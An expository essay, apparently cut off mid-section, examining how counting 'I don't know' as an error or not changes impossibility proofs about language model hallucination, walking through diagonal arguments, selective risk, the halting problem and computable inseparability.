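# How the definition of error changes impossibility proofs about language model reliability

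## What counts as an error, and what an impossibility proof can show

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue or answer text a user gives it. Such models often answer factual questions correctly but sometimes produce a hallucination, which here means a plausible falsehood stated as fact. Whether better engineering could eliminate hallucinations is partly a mathematical question, and since 2024 researchers have published several proofs that it could not. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) used computability theory to conclude that no language model can be free of them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists that conclusion among common misconceptions, arguing that a model can decline to answer. The mathematics in the two papers does not conflict, because Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count any departure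 from the one right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", whereas OpenAI counts only false answers.

### One question, five responses

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a retired village schoolteacher. The true date is 12 October, and it appeared in print once, in a parish newsletter. The model might respond with the right date, with a wrong one ("30 September"), with "in autumn", with "probably 30 September", or with "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a similar real case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and asked it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The real date is in autumn.

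How many of the five responses are errors depends on the rule:

| Response | Forced answering | Only falsehoods count | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 October" | pass | pass | 1 |
| "30 September" | fail | fail | −1 |
| "In autumn" | fail | pass | 0 |
| "Probably 30 September" | fail | depends on the reading | −1, or a milder penalty |
| "I don't know" | fail | pass | 0 |

Under forced answering, everything except the right answer fails. The last column uses the scoring from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and partly correct answers and abstentions earn nothing. Even with this scoring, "in autumn" is hard to grade, because the benchmark's example of a partly correct answer is "25" where the reference is 24.8, and a strict grader might not think a season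 comes that close to a date.

The answer "Probably 30 September" is harder to classify when the person's birthday is on another date. A grader who marks only the date will call it false. Someone who takes "probably" seriously will reply that the answer was a claim about likelihood, which one birthday cannot refute. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple and leaves out phrases like "I would guess".

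### The terms

The text a model responds to is the *prompt*. For each prompt, a theorem needs a *valid set*, the responses it accepts, and an *error set*, the responses it counts as errors. The people who write the theorem choose both, and they choose differently. In the setting of Xu and colleagues the valid set holds exactly one string, so the error set contains every other string there is. Kalai and colleagues, in the part of their 2026 paper that deals with birthdays, put two responses in the valid set, the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates in the error set. ("In autumn" belongs to neither set; the model in that setting has no way to produce it.)

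*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) allows any non-empty set of acceptable outputs. Its example is the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Neither "yes" nor "no" is an acceptable answer, but an explanation that the axioms don't settle the question is, so even an undecidable question can have a non-empty set of acceptable outputs.

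An *abstention* is a response that declines to answer. A *definite answer* makes a claim that can be true or false. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers systems that respond to yes-or-no questions with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and uses "hallucination" only for an incorrect definite answer. A system that never hallucinates in this sense is *sound*.

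Soundness is all or nothing, and for measurement one needs rates. These come from selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies systems which may decline some inputs. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $D$ the number that get a definite answer, and $W$ the number of those answers that are wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{D}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{W}{D}, \qquad \text{joint error rate} = \frac{W}{N}.$$

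The joint error rate equals coverage times selective risk, and it is easy to confuse with selective risk. A system that answers one question in ten and gets every answer wrong has a joint error rate of only 10% but a selective risk of 100%.

The difference also matters in practice, because a model can lower its joint error rate just by answering fewer questions. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a prompting method that makes a model assess what it knows before it answers. Across eleven models and 817 questions, the average joint error rate fell from 13.1% when the models answered every question to 8.9% when they answered 87.6% of them. Skipping the same share of questions at random would have lowered the rate to about 11.5%, so answering less accounts for somewhat over a third of the improvement. The rest reflects better choices about when to answer, or better answers.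 Selective risk, which random skipping would not change, fell from 13.1% to 10.3%.

A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns to events match how often those events occur. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 of being a person's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated but will nearly always be wrong when it has to name the date.

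### A thousand questions

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It gives a precise correct answer to 500 of them, a true but vague answer to 100 and a false answer to 100, and it abstains on the remaining 300. Its coverage is 70%, since a vague answer still commits to something. Its error rate could be any of these:

| What counts as a failure | Out of which responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything but a precise correct answer | all 1,000 | 50% |
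| A false answer | all 1,000 | 10% |
| A false answer | the 700 attempts | 14.3% |
| A false or vague answer | the 700 attempts | 28.6% |
| A false answer | the 500 responses that are not fully correct | 20% |

The model is the same in every row. The 50% is its failure rate under forced answering, the 10% its joint error rate and the 14.3% its selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines selective risk generally as the average loss over the questions that a system chooses to answer. The loss can be partial, so a vague answer can count as less than a full error. If it counts half as much as a false one, selective risk here is 150/700, or 21.4%.

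Jackson and colleagues call the 20% in the last row the hallucination rate. It is the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. This is worth measuring, but the rate can look alarming for a model that rarely errs. With 880 correct answers, 60 false ones and 60 abstentions, it would be 50%, although only 6% of all responses are false.

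Changing the definition can also change which of two models looks better. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Under forced answering, the older model looks slightly better, with 76% failures against 78%. The newer model looks better by joint error rate, at 26% against 75%, and by selective risk, at roughly 54% against 76%.

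### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem about language model reliability specifies what the model must do, what counts as failure, and the order of the quantifiers. Headlines usually include only the failure.

The demand may be hidden in the set-up. Xu and colleagues require a model trained only on prompts paired with their right answers to return some output for every possible prompt and to match the truth each time. They note that the result no longer applies once the model can consult outside sources such as a database. Kalai and colleagues build a different demand into their statistical lower bound, which applies to models whose probabilities fit their training data well enough to be roughly calibrated.

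Impossibility proofs also differ in how much error they establish: one error, infinitely many errors, or an error rate. A model that errs on every prompt longer than a billion characters, and on no others, makes infinitely many errors, but hardly any user will ever encounter one. Suzuki and colleagues make the general point that an infinite set of prompts can have an arbitrarily small probability, so proving that a model makes infinitely many errors does not establish how often they happen.

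The order of the quantifiers matters in these proofs. A "world" is a complete assignment of valid responses to prompts, so it settles everybody's birthday. Suppose the only question is the one about the schoolteacher's birthday, and every model must name a date. Whatever date a model names, there is a world in which her birthday falls a day later, so for every model there is a world in which it errs. But there is no single world in which every model errs. If there is one model for each of the 365 dates, which always gives that date, then one of them is right in any given world.

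Finding one world in which every model errs requires an endless supply of questions. If the models are listed in order, and the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on, then every model errs at least once in the same world.

For any list of models that a program can generate, Xu and colleagues construct one world in which all of them err. For computable models in general, they show only that each model errs in some world, which may differ from model to model. This second result is compatible with some model being perfect in the actual world, but it rules out a single training method that would succeed in every world. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger result, that there is one world in which every computable model errs on infinitely many prompts.

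The stronger order requires a world whose acceptable answers no program can produce. If some program could produce acceptable answers throughout that world, it would itself be a language model that never errs. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to birthdays or tax law therefore has to explain why no program can produce the relevant truths.

In an intermediate form, the claim holds for most worlds. Kalai and colleagues choose each correct answer at random, rather than to make a particular model fail, and show that for any training algorithm, their bound holds with probability at least 99% over the choice of world and training data. The result relies on the assumption that the facts follow no pattern, which is plausible for birthdays and much less so for arithmetic.

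### The model that always abstains

One bound shows on a small scale what happens when only the definition of error changes. It comes from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which concerns models that spend more computation on a question without receiving new information. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates, and let $I$ be the information about it that the model already holds. Then the share of right answers cannot exceed

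$$\frac{I + \log 2}{\log m},$$

however long the model computes. For a birthday about which the model knows nothing, $I = 0$ and $m = 365$, which puts the ceiling at about 12%. (The true chance is 1 in 365, so the bound is loose, but it will serve.)

If abstentions count as errors, every model has an error rate of at least 88%, however often it abstains, because it can answer at most 12% of such questions correctly. If only false answers count, the error rate is the share of questions answered minus the share answered correctly, so it is at least the share answered minus 12%. A model that always names a date still gives a false answer at least 88% of the time, and a model that answers 40% of the questions gives false answers to at least 28% of all such questions. For a model that answers none, the bound is negative and so places no limit on the error rate.

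A model that always outputs "I don't know" is a useful test for any theorem in this field. Kalai and colleagues (2025) raise it as the obstacle to proving that models err, because it makes no errors if "I don't know" doesn't count as one. Xu and colleagues also grant, in their discussion, that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Under their formal definition, however, it hallucinates almost always, because "I don't know" is not the one right string for the schoolteacher's birthday or for nearly anything else. Its coverage is zero and, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, its selective risk is undefined, because it gives no answers that could be wrong. It would still have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested on the index of Jackson and colleagues, with a score of 0.

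Requiring a system to answer a few questions does not remove the difficulty. Kalai and colleagues describe a model, built from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, that gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and its coverage is above zero. Imamura therefore takes the substantive question to be how large a domain a system can cover while remaining sound.

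If "I don't know" never counts as an error, a model that always gives that answer makes no errors. An impossibility theorem can therefore hold under this definition only if it includes a further requirement, such as that the model answer particular questions or closely fit its training data. How far the theorem applies to useful models depends on what that requirement is and whether they have to meet it.

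## Computability proofs that require the one right answer

The proof by Xu and colleagues covers any language model that is a computer program and returns some output for every prompt, no matter how it works or how much data it learns from. The result can be this general because the proof assumes forced answering, which counts an abstention as a failure. Other researchers still treat the result as a fixed limit. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) lists it under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling", and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to conclude that no present architecture can avoid hallucination.

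### The formal world

Xu and colleagues define a *formal world* by a function $f$ that gives every prompt $s$ exactly one correct output, $f(s)$. Prompts and outputs are finite strings of characters, so all possible prompts can be listed as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ The function has to be computable, which means that some program works out $f(s)$ for every $s$ in finite time. Any computable function is allowed, even one that counts "sharks are mammals" as a correct output.

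A model $h$ learns about this world from a stream of prompts paired with their right outputs. Its state after $i$ examples, written $h^{[i]}$, is a program that responds to every prompt. The model *hallucinates* with respect to $f$, in the paper's sense of the word, if

$$\text{for every } i \text{ there is an } s \text{ such that } h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s).$$

In other words, however many examples the model has seen, at least one of its outputs still differs from the right one.

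The definition allows a learner to make mistakes as long as they eventually stop. If the right output is 0 for all but finitely many prompts, a learner that repeats the answers it has seen and outputs 0 everywhere else may make a million mistakes. But it makes none after the last exception has appeared in its training data, so it does not hallucinate under this definition. The definition is strict about outputs because it compares strings. If the right answer is "October 12", both "12 October" and "I don't know" count as errors.

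The question is then whether one fixed training procedure could reach an error-free state in every computable world. According to Theorem 1, for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable world in which every state of every listed model errs on at least one prompt. Theorem 2 strengthens this to infinitely many prompts. According to Theorem 3, for any single computable model, there is a computable world in which each of its states errs on infinitely many prompts.

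### The diagonal argument

All three proofs use a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write one row for each model and one column for each prompt, and fill in the outputs. Here is the top corner of such a table, with invented entries:

| | Schoolteacher's birthday? | 7 × 6? | Capital of Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **30 September** | 42 | Canberra |
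| Model 1 | 12 October | **42** | Sydney |
| Model 2 | 1 October | 43 | **I don't know** |
| Right answer in the constructed world | 1 October | 43 | Canberra |

In the constructed world, the right answer to each question is something other than the diagonal entry (in bold), which is the output of the model in that row. Model 0 is therefore wrong about the birthday, and Model 1 is wrong about the multiplication, since 7 × 6 is 43 in this world. Model 2 agrees with the constructed world on the first two questions and answers "I don't know" to the third. That answer makes no claim, but it is a different string from "Canberra", so by the definition Model 2 also hallucinates.

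The proof needs only some computable rule that turns any string into a different one. Xu and colleagues suggest taking the next string in the list of all strings, but adding a full stop would also work. Under that rule, Model 1's "42" would be an error because the right answer was "42." with a full stop, and Model 2's "I don't know" would be a hallucination because it lacks the full stop.

In the actual proof, each row holds one training state of one model, because every state has to err. A numbering scheme, also due to Cantor, gives every state of every model a row by putting state $j$ of model $i$ in row $(i+j)(i+j+1)/2 + j$. The states learn from $f$ and $f$ depends on the states, but this is not circular if the examples arrive in the order of the list. The state in row $k$ has then been trained on at most the first $k$ right answers, which are already fixed when $f(s_k)$ is chosen.

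For Theorem 2, let $f(s_i)$ be a string that differs from the outputs of rows 0 through $i$. Such a string always exists because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many outputs to avoid. The state in row $k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and every later prompt. Theorem 3 is the special case where the list contains a single model.

### Making "I don't know" valid

A variant of this set-up changes only the valid set, which becomes $\{f(s), \text{IDK}\}$ for every prompt $s$, where IDK stands for "I don't know".

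One can still choose every $f(s_k)$ to differ from the output in row $k$, but an output that differs from $f(s_k)$ is no longer necessarily an error. Model 2's response about Australia is valid whatever the right capital is. A different choice of $f$ would not help, because $f$ determines only one of the two members of the valid set.

The constant abstainer, which always outputs "I don't know", is a computable model and makes no error in any world. It refutes Theorem 3 under the new rule, and it refutes Theorems 1 and 2 for every list that includes it.

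A less trivial counterexample is a memorizer, which repeats the right answers to prompts it has seen in training and abstains on all others. It too makes no error in any world, and its coverage grows as it learns. But if $f$ can be any computable function, no model can give a definite answer to a prompt outside its training data without being wrong in some world that fits the data perfectly. This is because two worlds can differ only in the right answer to that prompt. The training data are the same in both, so the trained model is the same too, and its answer is wrong in at least one of them.

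When abstention is allowed, the proof of Theorem 2 still gives a limit, but on coverage instead of errors. In the world the proof constructs, the state in row $k$ never gives the right answer from $s_k$ onward, so from that point it either abstains or is wrong. If it is sound, all its correct definite answers fall among the first $k$ prompts. Imamura regards the forced-answer result as standard and studies limits on coverage for yes-or-no questions.

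A rule could also fall in between, accepting "I don't know" for a stranger's birthday but not for a sum. The diagonal argument needs infinitely many prompts on which abstaining is an error, and there are infinitely many sums. But it also requires that the right answers can be chosen freely. A calculator gets the actual sums right, so the argument would apply only if their answers were as arbitrary as those in the table.

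### What the paper grants about refusal

Xu and colleagues remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and add that their result covers only "useful" models. But their theorems and proofs include no condition about usefulness. Adding one and making "I don't know" valid would restore the theorems only if "useful" excluded the memorizer, which correctly answers every question it has seen. To exclude the memorizer, the definition of "useful" would have to require definite answers to unseen prompts, and that requirement would then make errors unavoidable.

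One of the experiments follows a different rule from the theorem it accompanies. According to the theorem, for every computable learner there is a computable ordering of strings such that the learner, after seeing all comparisons among the first $2n$ strings, wrongly answers whether string $s_{2n+1}$ comes before $s_{2n}$. The proof defines the order of these two strings as the opposite of the learner's answer, and it covers only the answers "yes" and "no".

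In the experiment, Xu and colleagues showed five models examples of an invented order relation and asked whether further statements about it were true, allowing "unknown" as a reply. When a statement involved a string that was absent from the examples, a model could pass by replying "unknown" to all ten statements. Under the definition in the theorem, the same ten replies would be hallucinations. (All five models, which date from 2023 and 2024, failed anyway. Often they replied "unknown" to one statement and "true" to its reverse.)

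*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* credits Xu and colleagues with a dilemma in which refusing to answer reveals incompleteness and attempting an answer leads to hallucination. Under their definition, however, refusals and wrong answers fall into the same category, because both differ from $f(s)$. The dilemma is closer to what remains of the theorem once "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

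### Which world defeats which model

Even under forced answering, the theorems allow a model that makes no errors. The function $f$ is computable, so some program computes it, and that program is a model in the paper's sense. It ignores its training data and outputs $f(s)$, which in the world of the table gives the answers 1 October, 43 and Canberra. Theorem 3 in effect describes an opponent who reads one model's program and then chooses the facts.

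When the proof covers a list of models, a perfect model still exists but is not on the list. Xu and colleagues use running time to apply Theorem 1 to real systems. Current language models run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the prompt's length, and a program can generate a list that covers all such models. The $f$ that every listed model gets wrong somewhere must then take longer than polynomial time to compute, and so must any model that matches it. No program can generate a list of all computable models, because the diagonal construction would yield a computable function missing from that list.

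Some of the tasks that polynomial-time models cannot do look less contrived. One example in the paper is to list every string of length $m$ made from the letters a and b. There are $2^m$ of them, so for large enough $m$ a polynomial-time model cannot write out the whole answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on models from 2023 and 2024, and all of them failed by length 7, where the full answer has only 128 strings and 896 characters and would easily have fitted in a response. The prompt included an instruction not to share false information if the model didn't know the answer. But a model passed only if it produced all of the strings and no others, so declining to answer counted as a failure, as did an otherwise correct list with one string missing.

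The paper's appendix also has a positive theorem for forced answering. If the true $f$ belongs to a family of computable functions that a program can list, then some learner makes no errors after finitely many well-chosen examples, whichever member of the family is the true one. The standard method is to go through the list and use the first function that fits all the examples so far. Each wrong function listed before the true one disagrees with it on some prompt, and an example with that prompt eliminates the wrong function. Only finitely many functions come before the true one, so the learner eventually settles on it, but without any signal that it has done so.

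Requiring an answer thus makes perfection impossible only when the possible worlds are too varied for any program to list. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real language models because the formal world is part of the real one. This is correct in a limited sense, since anyone who has a deployed model's program can define a task that the model will fail, namely to output a different string from the one it outputs. But that task is about the model itself, and it gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays or chemistry.

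### Objections to the single right answer

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the theorems as mathematics but rejects the definitions behind them, partly because they count every kind of error as a hallucination. Xu imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1 and rejects the answer 2, insisting on 3. Once the model has learned to answer 3, the tester insists on 4, and so on. When the model finally replies that it doesn't know, the tester marks that wrong too. This is a fair picture of the diagonal construction. But the construction suits the question Ziwei Xu and colleagues ask, which is whether a guarantee could hold in every world, because one hostile world is enough to show that it could not.

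Bowen Xu also points out that real prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a model could in theory learn every answer. This defeats the theorems as stated, because a model that has memorized every answer makes no errors. The objection matters little in practice, because 26 letters and a space form about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters, far more than anyone could collect.

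The remaining objection is that questions rarely have one right answer. Many sentences can express the same fact, and "I don't know" differs from the true answer without being simply wrong. Allowing a set of right answers is not enough to avoid the impossibility result. Suzuki and colleagues already allow such sets in their theorem, but they construct a world where each valid set has exactly one member, and every computable model fails there. A definition that merely permits several right answers does not rule out such a world. Abstaining models escape the proof only if the definition requires every valid set to contain "I don't know".

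### One wrong answer in place of one right answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, do make use of larger valid sets. Their models assign probabilities to the outputs in a set $Y$. A relation $f_R$ gives each prompt a set of acceptable outputs, and the amount of "straying hallucination" is the total probability that the model gives to outputs outside that set. In their version of the diagonal argument, they take model $i$'s most probable output on prompt $s_i$, call it $y_i^*$, and accept everything else:

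$$f_R(s_i) = Y \setminus \{y_i^*\}.$$

This set contains every string except the model's most probable output. If that output is a definite answer, the set includes "I don't know" along with falsehoods. Applied to the table above, the construction would make "30 September" the only unacceptable response to the question about the schoolteacher's birthday, so even "Canberra" would be acceptable. The definition allows "I don't know" to be acceptable, but the construction excludes it whenever it is the model's most probable output. If every set had to contain "I don't know", a model that always gave that response would have no straying hallucination in any world.

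The error this proof guarantees can also be tiny. The most probable output has a probability of at least $1/|Y|$, where $|Y|$ is the number of possible outputs, and the theorem shows only that straying hallucination exceeds some tolerance below $1/|Y|$. For outputs of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) from a vocabulary of 50,000, $1/|Y|$ is about $10^{-470}$. If output length is unlimited, $|Y|$ is infinite and the argument gives no single tolerance that holds for all models.

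The proof also starts from an exhaustive list of all models and concludes that $f_R$ is computable, but these cannot both be true. If $f_R$ were computable, a program could search for an acceptable output to each prompt and return it. That program would be a model without errors, and it would be on the list. The theorem needs the same restriction to listable collections as Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues.

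Outside the formal part, Wang and colleagues discuss a model that is asked for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and they call silence or refusal a failure to complete the task. But they later recommend "principled abstention" when a question exceeds what the system can compute.

Their second kind of truth is probabilistic, and it is harsher on abstention. Here the truth for each prompt is a probability distribution $P_f$ over outputs, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution $P_h$ from it,

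$$\sum_y P_f(y)\,\log\frac{P_f(y)}{P_h(y)}.$$

When there is one right answer $y^*$, this equals $-\log P_h(y^*)$. The constant abstainer gives $y^*$ a probability of zero, so its error is infinite. Changing $P_f$ cannot make both answering and abstaining acceptable, because a distribution only specifies how often a model should do each. If $P_f$ gives half its probability to the right date and half to "I don't know", a model that always gives the right date also has infinite error, because it never abstains.

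### Measuring how often a model errs

Suzuki and colleagues object more to the focus on whether errors exist than to the definition of an error. They assume that users' prompts come from a probability distribution, and define a model's hallucination probability as the chance that its response to a prompt drawn from that distribution is not in the set of valid responses. If that set excludes "I don't know", this probability is the failure rate when the model is forced to answer.

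Their main theorem states that some training method brings this probability below any chosen level, with any chosen degree of confidence. It holds in every world in which each prompt has an acceptable output, including worlds that no program can compute. The training prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as the users' prompts, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs to know, for each length, a minimum share of prompts that are no longer than that.

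The training method in the proof memorizes the training examples and outputs the empty string for any unseen prompt. It works because there are finitely many prompts up to any given length. A large enough sample will very probably include all the common ones, and the rare and very long prompts together account for little of what users ask.

The number of training examples needed can be extremely large. Suppose that prompts consist of 26 letters and spaces, and that 95% of them have at most 20 characters. To get the hallucination probability below 10% with 90% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about $1.6 \times 10^{33}$ examples. Better training methods cannot avoid this in the worst case, because Suzuki and colleagues also prove that the necessary number of examples grows exponentially with prompt length. Without the information about length, no number of examples is enough for every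 distribution. For any training method and any number of examples, there is a world and a distribution of prompts for which the expected hallucination probability is at least one half.

They conclude from the positive theorem that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain the problem. This follows, provided that "data" includes quantities nobody could gather. They say that the theorem is meant as a rebuttal and that a realistic account would need assumptions about natural language.

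These results also change if "I don't know" counts as a valid answer to every prompt. If the memorizer outputs "I don't know" instead of the empty string, its hallucination probability is zero from the first example on, because every answer it has stored is acceptable. The theorem then describes how its coverage approaches 100%. The lower bound also becomes a limit on coverage. Its proof uses a pool of equally likely prompts at least twice as large as the training set, so the memorizer has seen at most half of them and must abstain on the rest.

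### Generalizing in an open world

Bowen Xu rejects the condition that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training data. Xu calls this condition the Closed World assumption and agrees that errors can become rare under it. Under the Open World assumption, a system faces an unlimited range of tasks and a future that may not resemble the past. Xu's example is a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered.

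Bowen Xu distinguishes false memorization, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalization, where it extends the data in a way that turns out wrong. Developers can in principle correct false memorization, since the training data are finite, but Xu argues that false generalization is inevitable in an open world. Xu does not count "I don't know" as simply wrong, but considers a system inadequate if it answers only what it has memorized. For example, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer 1 × 2. This requirement rules out the constant abstainer, which might otherwise seem to refute Xu's claim as well.

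That is a good argument against the memorizer, but the example doesn't show that error is inevitable. The value of 1 × 2 follows from the two facts the system already has, so the system can give it without risk as long as those facts are true. The earlier argument that every generalization is wrong in some world rests on the assumption that $f$ could be any function. A known rule excludes the worlds where it is false, and a sound system can then give every answer that follows from the rule.

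The turkey's prediction has no such support. The open-world argument shows that nobody can guarantee that predictions of this kind are true, but it doesn't show that any of them will be false. For example, a turkey at an animal sanctuary might be right every day of its life.

A developer could add a second model that detects doubtful answers and replaces them with "I don't know". Bowen Xu responds that the detector must also generalize to cases it has never seen, so it will make mistakes too. But when the detector mistakenly blocks a correct answer, the system does not give a false one. A detector that blocks every answer it cannot derive from known facts will block many correct answers, but it will let no false ones through if those facts are true.

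## Computability limits that remain when abstaining is allowed

Even when "I don't know" is always a valid response, computability can limit how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever.

A system can run a program for up to a million steps, answer "halts" if the program stops in that time, and abstain otherwise. It is sound because it gives a definite answer only after the program has stopped. Raising the limit to a billion steps widens its coverage and keeps it sound, and every program that halts does so within some limit. This system never answers "runs forever". It could do so when a program returns to exactly the same state as before, since the program must then repeat itself endlessly. But it would still abstain on programs that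 run forever without repeating a state, such as one that counts upwards.

No refinement of this kind covers every program. For any sound system that always responds with "halts", "runs forever" or "I don't know", Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, describe a "Gödel program" that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system outputs "halts", the program loops forever. If the system outputs anything else, the program halts. Both "halts" and "runs forever" would therefore be false, so a sound system has to abstain, even though the program then halts.

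This resembles the diagonal argument that Xu and colleagues use for forced answering, except that the construction chooses only the question and not the facts. Whether a program halts is a mathematical fact, the same in every world. A developer could add the right answer about this one program by hand, but the result would be a new system with a new Gödel program on which it must abstain.

Anyone who knows that the system is sound can follow the argument and conclude that its Gödel program halts, even though the system itself has to abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan infer that no system can be sound, be trusted to be sound, and solve every problem that a human can provably solve. The last condition is very strict, because failing on a single program violates it. A second computer system that assumes the first is sound could also work out that the program halts, so the argument does not place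 humans above machines in general.

### Coverage and separation

Imamura states the trade-off generally, for questions of the form "Is $x$ in $S$?", where $x$ is a natural number and $S$ is a set of natural numbers. A system is *sound* for $S$ if all its definite answers are correct. It *covers* a set $D$ if it gives a definite answer for every $x$ in $D$, so coverage here means a set of questions rather than the proportion answered.

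The theorem rests on a simple lemma. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ have no members in common, and that a system answers "Yes" for everything in $A$ and "No" for everything in $B$. Elsewhere it may respond in any way. Let $S_F$ be the set of all numbers for which it answers "Yes". Then

$$A \subseteq S_F \subseteq \mathbb{N} \setminus B,$$

which means that $S_F$ contains all of $A$ and nothing from $B$. Such a set *separates* $A$ from $B$. If the system is a program that always responds, $S_F$ is computable, because one can find out whether a number belongs to it by running the system.

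Logicians have long known of pairs of sets that no computable set separates, even though a program can list the members of each. They call such pairs *computably inseparable*. Let $A$ and $B$ be such a pair, and let $S$ be a suitable set that contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. In its basic case, Imamura's Theorem 3.4 states that no computable system that always responds can be sound for $S$ and also cover both $A$ and $B$. If one did, it would answer "Yes" throughout $A$ and "No" throughout $B$, so by the lemma it would provide a computable separator. Imamura presents this as a clearer way to state what a system gives up by abstaining, not as new mathematics.

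In arithmetic, for example, let $A$ be the set of sentences that the usual axioms prove, and $B$ the set they refute. If the axioms are consistent, no sentence is in both sets and some are in neither. The system only has to answer "Yes" to every sentence in $A$, "No" to every sentence in $B$, and give some response to the rest, where any response is allowed.

Suppose a program could do this. Scott Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives a short argument against a similar possibility, which is easy to adapt to systems that may abstain. Let Q be a program that submits the sentence "Q prints 1" to the system. If the system answers "Yes", Q prints 0. If the system answers "No" or abstains, Q prints 1. Since the system always responds, Q always finishes, and the axioms can prove the outcome of any finished computation by checking it step by step. After a "Yes", Q has printed 0,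 so the sentence is refutable and the system should have answered "No". After a "No" or an abstention, Q has printed 1, so the sentence is provable and the system should have answered "Yes".

A sound system will abstain on this sentence. The sentence then has a proof, which is little more than a record of Q's run. A system that never errs and always responds must therefore abstain on some questions that the axioms settle, as well as on some that they leave open.

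The freedom to respond arbitrarily to unsettled sentences makes the task easier. In Aaronson's version, the consistent guessing problem, a solver must give the output of a program that prints "yes" or "no", and may give either answer if the program runs forever. Jessica Taylor proves in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that a device that solved this problem would not in general be enough to solve the halting problem. Even so, no computer program can solve the consistent guessing problem.

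The obstacle disappears for theories too weak to describe arbitrary computations. Examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both but cannot define the set of whole numbers. For each theory, some algorithm correctly answers every question the theory settles, although Imamura notes that this does not establish whether a deployed language model will do so. Finite sets of questions, such as those about the birthdays of everyone alive, are also exempt, because a program can store the answers in a table.

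### Abstaining and never halting

The theorem's basic case requires the system to always respond. Without that requirement, a program could go through all possible proofs one at a time, answering "Yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence and "No" if it finds a refutation. This program is sound, assuming the axioms are true, and it answers every sentence they settle. On any other sentence it searches forever, and a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether an answer will come. Imamura counts only a visible response as an abstention, and shows that the limit also holds for systems that may run forever when the pairs of sets are harder ones, whose members no ordinary program can list.

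Requiring an algorithm to output "I don't know" instead of running forever can reduce its coverage only slightly, when coverage is measured as a share. *Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs* (Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch, 2018) considers the share of the first $n$ questions that an algorithm answers correctly, as $n$ grows without limit. Suppose an algorithm never gives a wrong answer but runs forever on some questions, and its coverage is at least 90%. Then another algorithm covers at least 89.9% without errors and signals that it will not answer the rest. One can make the loss as small as one likes, though not always zero. This is compatible with Imamura's theorem, which requires the system to answer *every* question in $A$ and $B$ and does not establish what share it must miss.

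### Strings that no short program can print

For some questions, however, a sound system can have almost no coverage. The clearest case comes from a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in the early 1970s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. But there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so more than 99.9% of the strings have no program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. A string is *incompressible* if no program shorter than the string can print it.

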